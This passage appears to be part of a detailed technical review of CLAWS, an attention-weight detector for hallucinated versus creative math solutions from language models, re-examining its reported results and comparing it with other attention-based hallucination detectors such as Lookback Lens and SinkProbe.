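Calibration prompts can contain all of a problem's references, while test prompts contain at most two. OpenMath2 has 1,811 calibration solutions for 29 problems, which require at least 91 prompts at 20 solutions per prompt. Its main test set has 1,463 solutions for 371 problems, which require at least 488 prompts at three per prompt. If Kim and colleagues added the references one at a time, as in CreativeMath, a rough estimate is that the average calibration prompt had at least two references and the average test prompt had about 1.2.

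Unlike length and difficulty, this mismatch would tend to make CLAWS look worse than it is. If the shares stay constant, having fewer references raises the references' feature, so test solutions would look more like typical ones than they should. Some evidence suggests the effect is small. If it did much harm, removing the references' feature should have improved the results, but it made them much worse on the main test set. Kim and colleagues see the varying number of references in the calibration set as an advantage because it makes the set more diverse.

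An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the weight has to go somewhere. In many language models, much of it goes to the first token or the first few tokens, whatever they are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and a later detector, SinkProbe, uses them deliberately. In the CLAWS prompt, the first tokens belong to the guideline.

In the worked example, the guideline receives 30% of the attention. If 25 of those 30 percentage points went to the first token, the guideline's feature would mostly measure how often heads had no more relevant token to attend to. A finding that hallucinated solutions focus on the guideline would then have nothing to do with the guideline's content. It would mean something like "heads collect less information from the text when a solution goes wrong". That might still be a useful signal, and it is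 arguably more plausible than a model failing at number theory because it attends too much to a list of criteria.

Two simple experiments could test this. One would leave the first few tokens out of the guideline's average, and the other would put the problem before the guideline. If the signal stayed at the start of the prompt instead of moving with the guideline, an attention sink would be the better explanation.

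Several of these explanations could be true at once. The most informative check would be to test a classifier that uses only the lengths of the five sections. Kim and colleagues had these lengths, because the formula for the features divides by them. If the classifier did about as well as CLAWS, the attention weights would add little.

### What it takes to use CLAWS

CLAWS needs access to a model's attention weights, which in practice means the model's parameters must be openly available. An open model might be able to substitute for a closed one, as with LLM-Check's scores, but the weights would then describe how the open model processes a solution rather than how the closed model generated it. Kim and colleagues used up to eight graphics processors for their small models and note that models with more than 20 billion parameters would need a lot of resources. They also tried three general-purpose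 models but dropped them because they were too large or not good enough at finding creative solutions.

The software also has to keep the attention weights long enough to add them up, and many fast implementations of attention never store them in full. A layer with 32 heads produces about 48 million weights for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 1,000 tokens. CLAWS needs only five running totals per head, so memory need not be a problem, but accessing the weights may require a slower implementation.

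Kim and colleagues report that CLAWS was the fastest of the six methods, excluding the time to generate the solution. According to their slides, the baselines require feeding the finished solution back into the model, whereas CLAWS collects attention weights during generation. But the model also computes the probabilities used for perplexity and the entropy scores during generation, so software could collect those at the same time. And if storing attention weights slows generation, the comparison leaves out that extra time.

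The most restrictive requirement is the prompt format. If someone only asks a model to solve a problem, the prompt has no guideline or references, so two of the five features can't be computed. Even if the prompt has every section, rewriting the guideline at twice the length could change every feature, and the old class centres might no longer fit. A new prompt format would therefore need a new labelled calibration set, as a new model might.

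The length limit is another constraint, because newer models' chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens. In a chain that long, a model might try several methods, abandon most of them and return to the references only at the end. A single average over the whole response would mix attention from the failed attempts with attention from the final solution.

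## How the detectors compare

Kim and colleagues compared CLAWS with the five baselines on solutions from the same five mathematics models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The two evaluators labeled the solutions.

The main test set contains 371 CreativeMath problems, with another 29 set aside for calibration. The other three sets come from *HARP* (2024), a collection of 5,409 American contest problems with an average of 2.14 human solutions each. Kim and colleagues removed 282 problems that also appear in CreativeMath, then proofs and other very hard or very long problems, which left 4,545. They report results separately for the AMC, the AIME, and the AHSME and AJHSME. These sets test whether a calibration on 29 problems carries over to thousands of others, but not how a detector handles problems that are new to the model, because all of HARP is public and 790 of its problems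 also appear in the MATH benchmark.

A detector also needs a rule for turning its numbers into a class. Kim and colleagues used class centres for CLAWS. For the baselines, they divided each score's range into 200 intervals and kept the thresholds with the best macro F1 on the calibration set. They also trained three classifiers on each detector's numbers: XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees; a neural network with at most 133 adjustable parameters; and TabM, which combines 32 small networks.

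### Three classes

The table gives results on the main test set, using class centres for CLAWS and thresholds for the baselines. The baseline columns show whichever of the five baselines did best.

| Model | Macro F1, CLAWS | Macro F1, best baseline | AUROC, CLAWS | AUROC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 46.0% | 35.8% (perplexity) | 62.1% | 56.5% (perplexity) |
| Mathstral | 46.1% | 28.9% (window entropy) | 63.7% | 47.1% (hidden score) |
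| OpenMath2 | 44.3% | 36.0% (logit entropy) | 60.7% | 53.2% (logit entropy) |
| OREAL | 40.2% | 36.2% (logit entropy) | 59.5% | 53.1% (logit entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43.4% | 45.3% (logit entropy) | 59.3% | 59.8% (logit entropy) |

CLAWS is a weak classifier, but it did better than guessing for every model. Guessing scores at most 33.3% on macro F1 and 50% on AUROC.

Kim and colleagues write that CLAWS came first on the test set across all four metrics, and their conference slides extend this to every dataset. Their own table doesn't support either claim. Logit entropy beat CLAWS on Qwen in weighted F1, macro F1 and AUROC, and on OREAL in weighted F1. With five models and four metrics, each test set has 20 comparisons:

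| Test set | Comparisons CLAWS won | AUROC of CLAWS, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 16 of 20 | 59.3–63.7% |
| AMC | 18 of 20 | 54.8–58.1% |
| AHSME and AJHSME | 14 of 20 | 54.4–58.2% |
| AIME | 8 of 20 | 49.3–54.5% |

(The AIME count assumes that two figures for the attention score on OpenMath2, an average precision of 48.59% and an AUROC of 32.59%, are in each other's columns.)

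CLAWS won most of the comparisons, but its scores fall on all three HARP sets and are close to chance on the AIME. Part of the drop may come from the mix of problems. The main test set includes problems from the AMC 8 up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a detector can raise its score by recognizing hard problems, without learning anything about the solutions.

The HARP counts show how much this can matter. If DeepSeek-Math's solutions from all three sets were pooled, a rule that flagged every AIME solution as hallucinated and nothing else would catch 772 of the 2,626 hallucinated solutions and wrongly flag 388 of the 3,478 correct ones, for an AUROC of 59%. On any one of the sets, the same rule would score 50%. CLAWS scores above 50% on most of the separate sets, so it must be detecting more than which contest a problem came from. But difficulty also varies within each contest,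 and CLAWS might be detecting that.

### What a constant guess scores

OREAL generated 1,390 solutions for the main test set, of which 932 are labeled hallucinated. A detector that labeled every solution hallucinated would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 67.1% for that class, so its F1 would be 80.3%. Its F1 for the other two classes would be zero, so its macro F1 would be $80.3/3 = 26.8\%$ and its weighted F1 would be $80.3 \times 932/1390 = 53.8\%$.

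CLAWS had a macro F1 of 40.2%, which shows that it found some solutions from the smaller classes. Its weighted F1 of 54.2% is almost the same as that of a detector that gives every solution the same label. On OREAL's AIME solutions, the constant guess does better on this measure, with 73.1% against 60.0% for CLAWS.

Several trained baselines made exactly this guess. Perplexity, logit entropy and the attention score all have a weighted F1 of 53.83% and a macro F1 of 26.76% on OREAL when used with TabM. Kim and colleagues shade such entries grey to warn readers. They attribute CLAWS's poor results on the HARP sets to OREAL's many hallucinated solutions, since the imbalance makes good class centres hard to find. The calibration set has only 83 creative solutions by OREAL.

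### Thresholds that flagged nothing

For the two-class test, Kim and colleagues merged the typical and creative classes, leaving the yes-or-no question the baselines were designed for. CLAWS had an AUROC between 53.4% (Qwen) and 69.3% (Mathstral) on the main test set. No baseline got above 53.1% on any model. Kim and colleagues call CLAWS's performance "overwhelmingly superior".

However, the baseline figures look wrong. Window entropy on DeepSeek-Math has an AUROC of 50.00% and a macro F1 of 30.34%, exactly what a detector would score if it flagged nothing. On Mathstral, perplexity, window entropy and the attention score also score like a detector that flags nothing.

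The procedure that Kim and colleagues describe shouldn't produce this result. Of Mathstral's 1,804 calibration solutions, 1,192 are hallucinated, so flagging every solution gives a macro F1 of 39.8%, while flagging none gives 25.3%. A threshold at one end of the range flags practically everything, so a search for the highest macro F1 would never end at a threshold that flags practically nothing. Perhaps the search maximized something else, such as the F1 of the correct solutions alone, which for a useless detector is highest when it accepts everything.

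A shift in the scores between the calibration and test sets could also put every test solution on one side of a threshold. But the trained classifiers learned from the same calibration set, and window entropy worked for them. On DeepSeek-Math, all three gave it a macro F1 of 63.87%, almost certainly by dividing its range at the same point. The published F1 scores are enough to work out how many solutions each rule flagged:

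| Detector on DeepSeek-Math | Hallucinated solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | AUROC of these decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window entropy, published threshold | 0 of 798 | 0 of 616 | 50.0% |
| Window entropy, trained classifiers | 736 of 798 | 384 of 616 | 64.9% |
| CLAWS, class centres | 513 of 798 | 177 of 616 | 67.8% |

When a detector makes only yes-or-no decisions, its AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinated solutions it flags and the share of correct solutions it accepts. Fitting the decision threshold properly reduces CLAWS's lead over window entropy on this measure from 17.8 points to 2.8.

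CLAWS missed 36% of the hallucinated solutions and flagged 29% of the correct ones. Window entropy missed only 8% of the hallucinated solutions but flagged 62% of the correct ones, so it would be a bad filter for anyone looking for new methods.

### Results with trained classifiers

Trained classifiers output a probability for each class, and Kim and colleagues calculate AUROC from these probabilities instead of from yes-or-no decisions. That change can raise the AUROC by itself. With XGBoost, window entropy on DeepSeek-Math goes from 50.0% to 68.1%, and CLAWS goes from 67.8% to 73.2%. The next table averages the two-class AUROC over the five models:

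| Detector | Threshold or class centres | XGBoost | Neural network | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 50.2% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Window entropy | 50.2% | 66.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Logit entropy | 50.6% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden score | 49.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| Attention score | 49.8% | 63.2% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| CLAWS | 63.1% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 72.3% |

All five baselines look useless in the first column, where CLAWS leads the best of them by about 12 points. In the other three columns, only logit entropy looks useless, and CLAWS leads the best baseline by between 3 and 6 points.

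CLAWS still has the highest two-class AUROC in 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three classifiers. Its median lead over the best baseline is 3.6 points. Window entropy beats it on Mathstral with XGBoost (71.0% against 70.1%), and perplexity beats it on Qwen with TabM (74.4% against 71.2%).

A lead of 3.6 points is only slightly larger than chance could produce. Kim and colleagues publish no error bars, but for DeepSeek-Math the AUROC of CLAWS with class centres has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points if all solutions are independent. The main test set has three solutions per prompt, and if those three always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be more than 4 points. The lead is more convincing because it appears for nearly every model, but all five models worked on the same problems, so their results are not fully independent.

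The three-class results follow a similar pattern. CLAWS comes first in 12 of the 15 combinations, and its best AUROC rises to 73.4%, on OpenMath2 with the neural network. On Mathstral with a neural network, its lead shrinks from 16.6 points to 1.7. On Qwen, perplexity has a higher macro F1 than CLAWS (46.3% versus 45.3%).

This success doesn't show that perplexity measures creativity. Lu and colleagues point out that perplexity depends heavily on a model's confidence. A confident model may simply be right more often. On Qwen with TabM, perplexity does much better with two classes (74.4%) than with three (65.4%), as one would expect if it separates correct solutions from incorrect ones but does little to identify which correct ones are new.

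Logit entropy on Qwen shows how unstable these results can be. Its three-class macro F1 is the best of the six detectors when used with thresholds (45.3%) and the worst when used with the neural network (23.1%). Its two-class AUROC with the network is 40.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the pattern the network learned from the calibration set was reversed in the test set. The calibration set has only 29 problems, so a pattern that holds for a few of them can easily reverse elsewhere.

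Some of the published figures are also copying errors. In the two-class table, all five baselines have the same scores on Qwen's AMC solutions as on its main test set. The AMC figures can't be right, because they include an average precision of 57.5% for flagging nothing. That matches the share of correct solutions in the main set (782 of 1,360), but the share in the AMC set is 79.1% (2,413 of 3,050). Flagging nothing on the AMC set would give a weighted F1 of 69.9%. CLAWS scored 72.1%, so its apparent lead of 24 points over the best baseline may be about 2 points.

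Another error understates CLAWS's performance. In the XGBoost results for Qwen with equal class sizes, three of CLAWS's four scores are the same as those of the attention score detector. Weighted and macro F1 must be equal when all classes are the same size, so CLAWS's macro F1 should presumably be 42.1% instead of the printed 36.6%.

### Equal class sizes

Large hallucinated classes make several of these numbers hard to interpret, so Kim and colleagues repeated the three-class test with classes of equal size. They kept all the creative solutions and randomly drew the same number from each of the other two classes. For DeepSeek-Math, this gave 160 solutions per class in the main test set.

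With three equal classes, the AUROC of a detector's decisions is $0.25 + 0.75a$, where $a$ is the share of solutions it classifies correctly. The published AUROCs therefore give the accuracy, for which guessing scores a third:

| Model | Test solutions | Accuracy, CLAWS | Accuracy, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 480 | 49.4% | 37.9% (window entropy) |
| Mathstral | 462 | 47.6% | 39.6% (window entropy) |
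| OpenMath2 | 291 | 44.7% | 36.4% (logit entropy) |
| OREAL | 267 | 31.1% | 34.5% (logit entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 609 | 32.8% | 45.6% (logit entropy) |

For the first three models, CLAWS has a clear lead and classifies slightly less than half the solutions correctly. For OREAL and Qwen it does no better than guessing, and on OREAL its macro F1 of 25.3% is the lowest of the six detectors. Kim and colleagues say that CLAWS performed best overall here, and they again say in their slides that it wins for all models on all metrics.

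Class centres seem to be a poor way to use the CLAWS features for OREAL and Qwen, perhaps because balancing the calibration set left OREAL with only 249 examples. The features themselves may still be useful. With TabM, the macro F1 of CLAWS on the balanced OREAL set is 44.2%, compared with 37.0% for the best baseline. On Qwen it is 41.1%, compared with 40.4%.

### Can CLAWS recognize a creative solution?

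None of the published scores is for the creative class alone, and a detector can raise its macro F1 just by catching hallucinations. For DeepSeek-Math, the two published F1 averages alone are consistent with a creative-class F1 anywhere from 0% to 43%. Labelling every solution "creative" would give a creative-class F1 of 20%.

One way to test whether CLAWS distinguishes creative solutions from typical ones is to compare its score with what it would get by assigning those two labels at random. In its two-class decisions for DeepSeek-Math, CLAWS accepted 724 solutions, of which 439 were correct. If it accepted creative and typical solutions equally often, about 114 of the 439 were creative. Labeling a random quarter of the 724 "creative" and the rest "typical" would give F1 scores of about 69% for the hallucinated class, 49% for the typical class and 17% for the creative class, for an average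 of 44.8%. CLAWS scored 46.0% when it assigned all three labels itself.

The next table repeats this calculation for the other models, in each case with the random share that gives the best result:

| Model | Macro F1, CLAWS with three classes | Macro F1, two-class decisions plus a random split |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Mathstral | 46.1% | 46.4% |
| OpenMath2 | 44.3% | 43.1% |
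| OREAL | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43.4% | 35.5% |

For three of the five models, randomly splitting solutions between creative and typical works about as well as CLAWS. This doesn't prove that CLAWS can't tell the two apart. Its two-class and three-class versions use different encoders and centres, so the three-class version may catch fewer hallucinations and make up for it on the creative class. The larger gap for Qwen could mean that CLAWS recognizes some of Qwen's creative solutions, or only that the three-class version caught hallucinations better than the very weak two-class version.

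A trained classifier probably does somewhat better. With the neural network, the same calculation for DeepSeek-Math gives 47.0% for the random split, and CLAWS scored 49.7%. Still, CLAWS could have reached the published averages with little ability to detect creativity, which is what distinguishes it from an ordinary hallucination detector. A table of how many solutions from each class CLAWS assigned to each class would show how well it detects creativity, and Kim and colleagues must have had those numbers to compute their scores.

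### Advantages in the set-up

CLAWS had two advantages unrelated to attention. One is that Kim and colleagues picked the best of 20 random seeds. They don't specify whether they compared the seeds on the calibration set, which would be ordinary fitting like the search through thresholds, or on the test set, which would inflate the result. The best of 20 random draws is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so if macro F1 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, picking the best would add almost 2 points.

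The small neural network has the same uncertainty, but Kim and colleagues picked the best of 20 seeds for every detector there. They report no seed selection for XGBoost and TabM, and CLAWS leads by an average of 3 to 4 points on those two, so seed selection can't explain all of its lead.

CLAWS's other advantage is that it has five features instead of one. The trained results make the combined baseline suggested earlier look more promising, because the hidden score and window entropy measure quite different things and both do fairly well. If a classifier with all five baseline scores matched CLAWS, the advantage would come from having several features, not from how the model divides its attention among the sections.

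Running time shouldn't determine the choice of detector, because every detector takes little time compared with generating the solution, and better software could narrow the differences. In measurements by Kim and colleagues, CLAWS was the fastest and the attention score was second. The hidden score, which requires computing singular values, was slower than the attention score. Window entropy was the slowest of the three scores based on token probabilities.

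### The missing length control

With XGBoost, window entropy has an average AUROC of 66.7% and logit entropy 50.3%, although both are calculated from the same token entropies. A short burst of uncertainty may be a good sign of an error, but window entropy also tends to rise with length, so it may partly be measuring length. The attention score also tends to change with length, and it too does much better than logit entropy.

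Response length, which could affect the CLAWS features, has been a strong baseline in other studies. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses were consistently longer and varied more in length, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length had an AUROC of 84.3%. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the category of case raised it to just 85.8%.

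Hallucination rates don't always rise steadily with response length. In *HalluCXR*, 59% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations, compared with 35% of the next fifth and 97% of the longest. The lengths-only test suggested earlier for CLAWS would therefore need a classifier that can fit a rate that falls and then rises, like the ones Kim and colleagues already trained.

Another approach is to compare solutions of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector called the Latent Critic by dividing outputs into four groups by length. The detector's AUROC was between 95.5% and 98.0% in every group, so length can't account for most of its success. Its AUROC dropped to 86.5% for the longest tenth of outputs, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on 31 examples. If CLAWS kept its AUROC of about 70% within groups of similar length,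 the attention weights would have to carry information that length doesn't.

The main test set has three solutions per prompt, so detectors could also be compared there on solutions to the same prompt, as suggested earlier for the calibration set. On pairs of one hallucinated and one correct solution, the score of a detector that mostly recognizes hard problems would fall to about 50%.

All of these controls could use existing solutions and labels. Kim and colleagues give a GitHub address for their code, but no independent replication of CLAWS seems to have appeared by October 2026.

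## Other detectors that read attention

Several other detectors use a model's attention weights to look for errors. All of them have two classes, correct and hallucinated, and most of the tests used factual questions or summaries instead of mathematics. The results show how well attention weights can reveal errors without dividing the prompt into five sections, and the papers offer competing explanations of why this works.

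### Lookback Lens

The detector most similar to CLAWS, *Lookback Lens*, came out a year earlier. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a model is given the right facts, such as in an article to summarize, and still gets them wrong. They suspected that this happens when the model attends too little to the given text and too much to its own output.

For one attention head and one new token, let $c$ be the average weight per token on the given text and $r$ the average weight per token on what the model has written so far. The lookback ratio is

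$$\frac{c}{c+r}.$$

The Lookback Lens ratio is almost a CLAWS feature with two sections instead of five. The main difference is that Lookback Lens keeps a separate ratio for every head in every layer (1,024 ratios for Llama-2-7B), while CLAWS averages over the heads of the last layer.

Like the CLAWS features, the lookback ratio depends on length. Suppose a head always puts 65% of its attention on a 670-token prompt and the rest on the model's output. Its ratio is 0.22 when the model has written 100 tokens and 0.62 when it has written 600.

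Chuang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 summaries and 2,655 answers in which GPT-4o had marked the false passages. The regression turns a weighted sum of the ratios into a probability. In a check on 70 summaries, people agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's verdicts. The detector had an AUROC of 85.3% when trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 82.0% when trained on summaries and tested on answers. A classifier that used hidden states did about as well (83.6% and 84.7%).

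Those figures are for passages that GPT-4o had already separated into true and false. With a sliding window of eight tokens, which is closer to how someone would use a detector, Lookback Lens fell to about 66% on the new task, and the detector based on hidden states fell below 60%.

The idea behind the ratio suits summaries better than new solutions. A summary should stay close to its source, but the CLAWS prompt calls for a method that the references don't contain. Lower attention to the references might therefore be appropriate when a model writes solution B, which lifts the exponent.

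### Attention sinks

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built the SinkProbe detector around attention sinks, the tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they mean. If $a_{u,i}$ is the weight that token $u$ places on token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the sink score of token $i$ in one head is

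$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{u,i},$$

which is roughly the average attention it receives from the tokens after it. SinkProbe keeps the few highest scores in each head, regardless of which tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a logistic regression. The labels come from a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer, with some manual review.

A head can put a large weight on a token and still collect little information from it, because the head multiplies the weight by a vector called the token's value, which is close to zero for many sinks. A head with nothing relevant to attend to can put its weight on these sinks. Binkowski and colleagues found that their probe tended to rely on the less common sinks with large value vectors, which do affect the model's computation. They suggest that in hallucinated answers the model relies on its prior habits more than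 on the input, but acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this.

SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets. The next table gives the results on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems:

| Detector | Trained on labels | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | No | 74.3% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 71.2% |
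| Same self-weights, trained probe | Yes | 81.9% | 78.2% | 81.2% | 79.7% |
| Lookback Lens | Yes | 83.5% | 84.3% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| SinkProbe | Yes | 84.5% | 85.4% | 82.4% | 81.1% |

The differences between the last two rows are small compared with the variation between test folds. The detectors in the first two rows both start from the weights that tokens place on themselves, but the second uses labels to decide how to combine these weights, which adds 4 to 9 points. Much of these detectors' performance may therefore come from the labels rather than the particular attention feature.

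SinkProbe's results also make it more plausible that the guideline feature in CLAWS partly measures a sink. The strongest sink was nearly always in the prompt, and Binkowski and colleagues say that this sink alone provides a strong signal.

The weaker sinks appeared increasingly often in the model's own answer, especially on GSM8K. CLAWS would miss these because it averages over the whole response.

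### Concentrated or scattered attention

Another approach ignores where the attention goes and measures only how concentrated it is. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, compared each head's weights with a uniform distribution, in which every token gets the same weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

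$$D = \log T - H, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i \log a_i.$$

Attention spread evenly over four tokens gives a divergence of 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and putting all the weight on one token gives the maximum, 1.39. The maximum grows with the length of the text, so this feature also depends on length.

Van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the answer and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 76.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, 78.9% for Mistral-7B and 94.5% for Qwen3-4B. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it was around 84% for all three.

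Van Dijk also checked whether length could explain the result, which Kim and colleagues didn't do for CLAWS. On TriviaQA, the lengths of the prompt and the answer predicted correctness hardly better than chance, so length can't explain the result there. But those answers are short. The same check on GSM8K, where a solution takes several steps, would be more relevant to mathematics.

Another of van Dijk's experiments supports the worry that detectors recognize hard problems instead of bad solutions. A detector that used only attention within the prompt reached an AUROC of 76.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 87.1% for attention during the answer. A score computed from the prompt alone is the same for every solution to that prompt, so it can't distinguish solution B from solution D, which rests on an invented rule.

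More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the entropy $H$ directly. They averaged it over the heads in each layer and took the standard deviation across layers. They call this "temporal" dispersion, although it compares layers within a single step. If three layers have entropies of 1, 2 and 3 at one step and 3, 4 and 5 at the next, the dispersion is 0.82 both times, even though attention has become much more scattered.

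They tested it with small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A logistic regression used either three features of the output probabilities or four features of attention, of which dispersion was one:

| Test | Output features | Attention features | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.9 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion parameters | 62.6% | 67.5% | 4.9 |
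| MATH-500, 3 billion parameters | 58.2% | 65.8% | 7.6 |

More and Pawar suggest that attention becomes more informative in larger models and on harder problems, though they point out that they didn't vary the two independently. The table suggests otherwise, since the attention features do worse in each successive row and the gain grows only because the output features get worse faster.

The gain may also have little to do with dispersion, because the attention set includes average and maximum entropy, and More and Pawar report that both carried significant weight in the classifier. They had only 254 solutions for the larger model. They computed their 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 9.5 points by splitting these solutions in many ways, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

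### Detectors without a trained probe

Two of the detectors don't train a classifier at all. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, built on an earlier method called RAUQ, which passes confidence from one token to the next. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $a_t$ is the attention that it pays to the previous token, the confidence in token $t$ is

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1},$$

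where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $p_t = 0.8$ and $c_{t-1} = 0.9$. With an attention weight of 0.6 the new confidence is 0.67, and with a weight of 0.1 it is 0.45. The method averages the negative logarithms of these values over the answer and takes the highest result from any layer.

In one of their variants, Hajji and colleagues replaced $a_t$ with the average attention to the input tokens. They wanted to compare two kinds of hallucination. In their usage, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts or oversteps the prompt, and an "extrinsic" one comes from a gap in what the model knows. (This is not the sense of "extrinsic" used for summaries.)

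Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, did best on extrinsic hallucinations but failed on intrinsic ones. On self-contradictory passages, it had an AUROC of 46.9% with Qwen-2.5-7B, against 72.2% for the input variant. Hajji and colleagues explain that a contradictory prompt makes a model give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so the sampled answers don't disagree.

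Attention to the input probably doesn't explain the 72.2%. Attention weights over the input add up to at most 1, so with 600 input tokens their average can't exceed 1/600. The second term of the formula is then close to zero, and the score depends almost entirely on token probabilities. Yet perplexity, which uses the same probabilities, scored only 50.4%.

Answer length could explain the gap. Hajji and colleagues don't specify a starting value for the confidence. If it is $p_1$, every token except the first gets multiplied by $\alpha$, and longer answers look less certain regardless of their content.

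Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used attention to rewrite the question. Their method, AGSER, works as follows:

1. Ask the question and save the answer.
2. Rank the question's tokens by how much attention the last one pays to them, averaged over all layers.
3. Ask a second question made of the top two-thirds of the tokens, and a third made of the rest.
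4. Measure how much the wording of each new answer overlaps with that of the original one.
5. Subtract the second overlap from the first. A low result indicates a hallucination.

If the model knows the answer, it should be able to produce it again from the important words but not from the leftover words. On questions about books, films and countries, AGSER had an AUROC between 77.6% and 98.8% with four models. Nearly all of this came from the important words, since the leftover words alone had an average AUROC of 57.5%. Repeating the test with a random two-thirds of the tokens would show how much the attention ranking contributes.

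AGSER would probably work badly on contest problems. Removing a third of the tokens from "the largest power of 2 that divides $13^4 - 11^4$" could easily remove an exponent and change the problem. A model can also word the same proof in many ways, so the overlap between two correct solutions may be small.

### Which detectors use labels

"Zero-shot" and "unsupervised" don't always mean that a detector works without labels. More and Pawar use both words for their dispersion measure and write that it needs no additional probe training, but every AUROC they report comes from a classifier trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect. Hajji and colleagues didn't train a classifier, but they chose $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on labelled benchmarks that they also used for testing.

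*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses "zero-shot" to mean that the labels come from other models. Using labels from other models would help a detector like CLAWS, which otherwise needs a new calibration set for each model. This is difficult because heads in the same position do different things in different models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B head by head for one hallucinated token and found a correlation of 0.04.

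LEMON is a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Its better version had an average AUROC of 69.4% when trained on five models and tested on a sixth. Token probabilities scored 59.8% and Lookback Lens 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Lookback Lens had earlier transferred better from Llama-2-7B to the 13-billion-parameter version (73.5% and 78.2%), but those models belong to the same family, and Chuang and colleagues fitted a mapping between their heads.

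CLAWS avoids this obstacle because an average over heads doesn't depend on their order either. Its class centres might therefore transfer between models, although the relative importance of the five sections varied by model.

| Detector | Source of the labels | AUROC on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | GPT-4o's marks on false passages | 81.6–84.3% on GSM8K, retrained by Binkowski and colleagues |
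| SinkProbe | A language model's comparison with reference answers | 81.1–85.4% on GSM8K |
| Attention divergence | Final answers | 76.7–94.5% on GSM8K |
| Attention dispersion | Final answers | 69.9% on GSM8K, 65.8–67.5% on MATH-500 |
| RAUQ variants | Benchmark labels, used to choose one number | Not tested |
| AGSER | None for training | Not tested |
| LEMON | Labelled outputs of other models | Not tested |

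The scores on GSM8K look much better than CLAWS's, but GSM8K's problems are far easier and the prompts don't contain reference solutions for a model to copy. On MATH-500, whose problems are closer to those in CLAWS, the attention features scored within the range of CLAWS's two-class results.

None of these tests on mathematics measured whether a solution's reasoning was valid, so a solution like D would count as correct.

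### Where the explanations conflict

The studies partly agree on which layers matter. Van Dijk found the largest differences between correct and incorrect answers in the middle layers. Binkowski and colleagues found the most useful sinks in the middle and final layers, and AGSER worked better with the middle layer than with the first or the last. But the choice of layers often makes little difference. Removing the middle third of the layers from van Dijk's detector lowered its AUROC only from 85.8% to 84.4%, and CLAWS did about equally well with every layer that Kim and colleagues tried.

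Findings about individual heads are less consistent. Van Dijk's probe did not select any one head in all three models, and removing the 50 most influential heads from one model slightly improved the result. The signal seems to be spread over many heads that carry similar information.

Van Dijk also reports that the signal is concentrated on names and numbers, because 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence (the top 1%) were names. The analysis covered 1,445 words, so that is about 11 of 15 words. About two-thirds of all the words were names, so one would expect 10 of the 15 by chance.

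The studies conflict most over what attention does when a model makes a mistake:

- Binkowski and colleagues associate errors with attention that concentrates on a few sinks.
- More and Pawar associate them with sudden scattering. In their classifier, a high maximum entropy predicted failure, but a high average entropy pointed the other way.
- Van Dijk gives both accounts. He first suggests that unreliable knowledge makes attention diffuse, then that hallucinations come from concentrating on misleading tokens. In his results, extreme concentration was more common in incorrect answers.
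- Chuang and colleagues expect a hallucinating model to attend more to its own output. In CLAWS, Qwen's hallucinated solutions had a lower value for the response than its typical ones, although longer responses could also cause this.

Researchers disagree even about how to interpret the older attention score. Sriramanan and colleagues treated a high score as a sign of hallucination, whereas Binkowski and colleagues describe hallucinated text as having lower scores.

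A trained probe can detect errors even if none of these explanations is right. It learns a separate weight for each head, so concentrated attention can count toward an error in one head and against it in another. Its AUROC is evidence that attention differs between correct and incorrect answers, but not that errors share a single pattern.

### False alarms on new correct methods

Someone looking for new methods needs to know how often a two-class detector would flag a solution like B. None of the seven papers discussed here reports this, and none of their detectors has a creative class.

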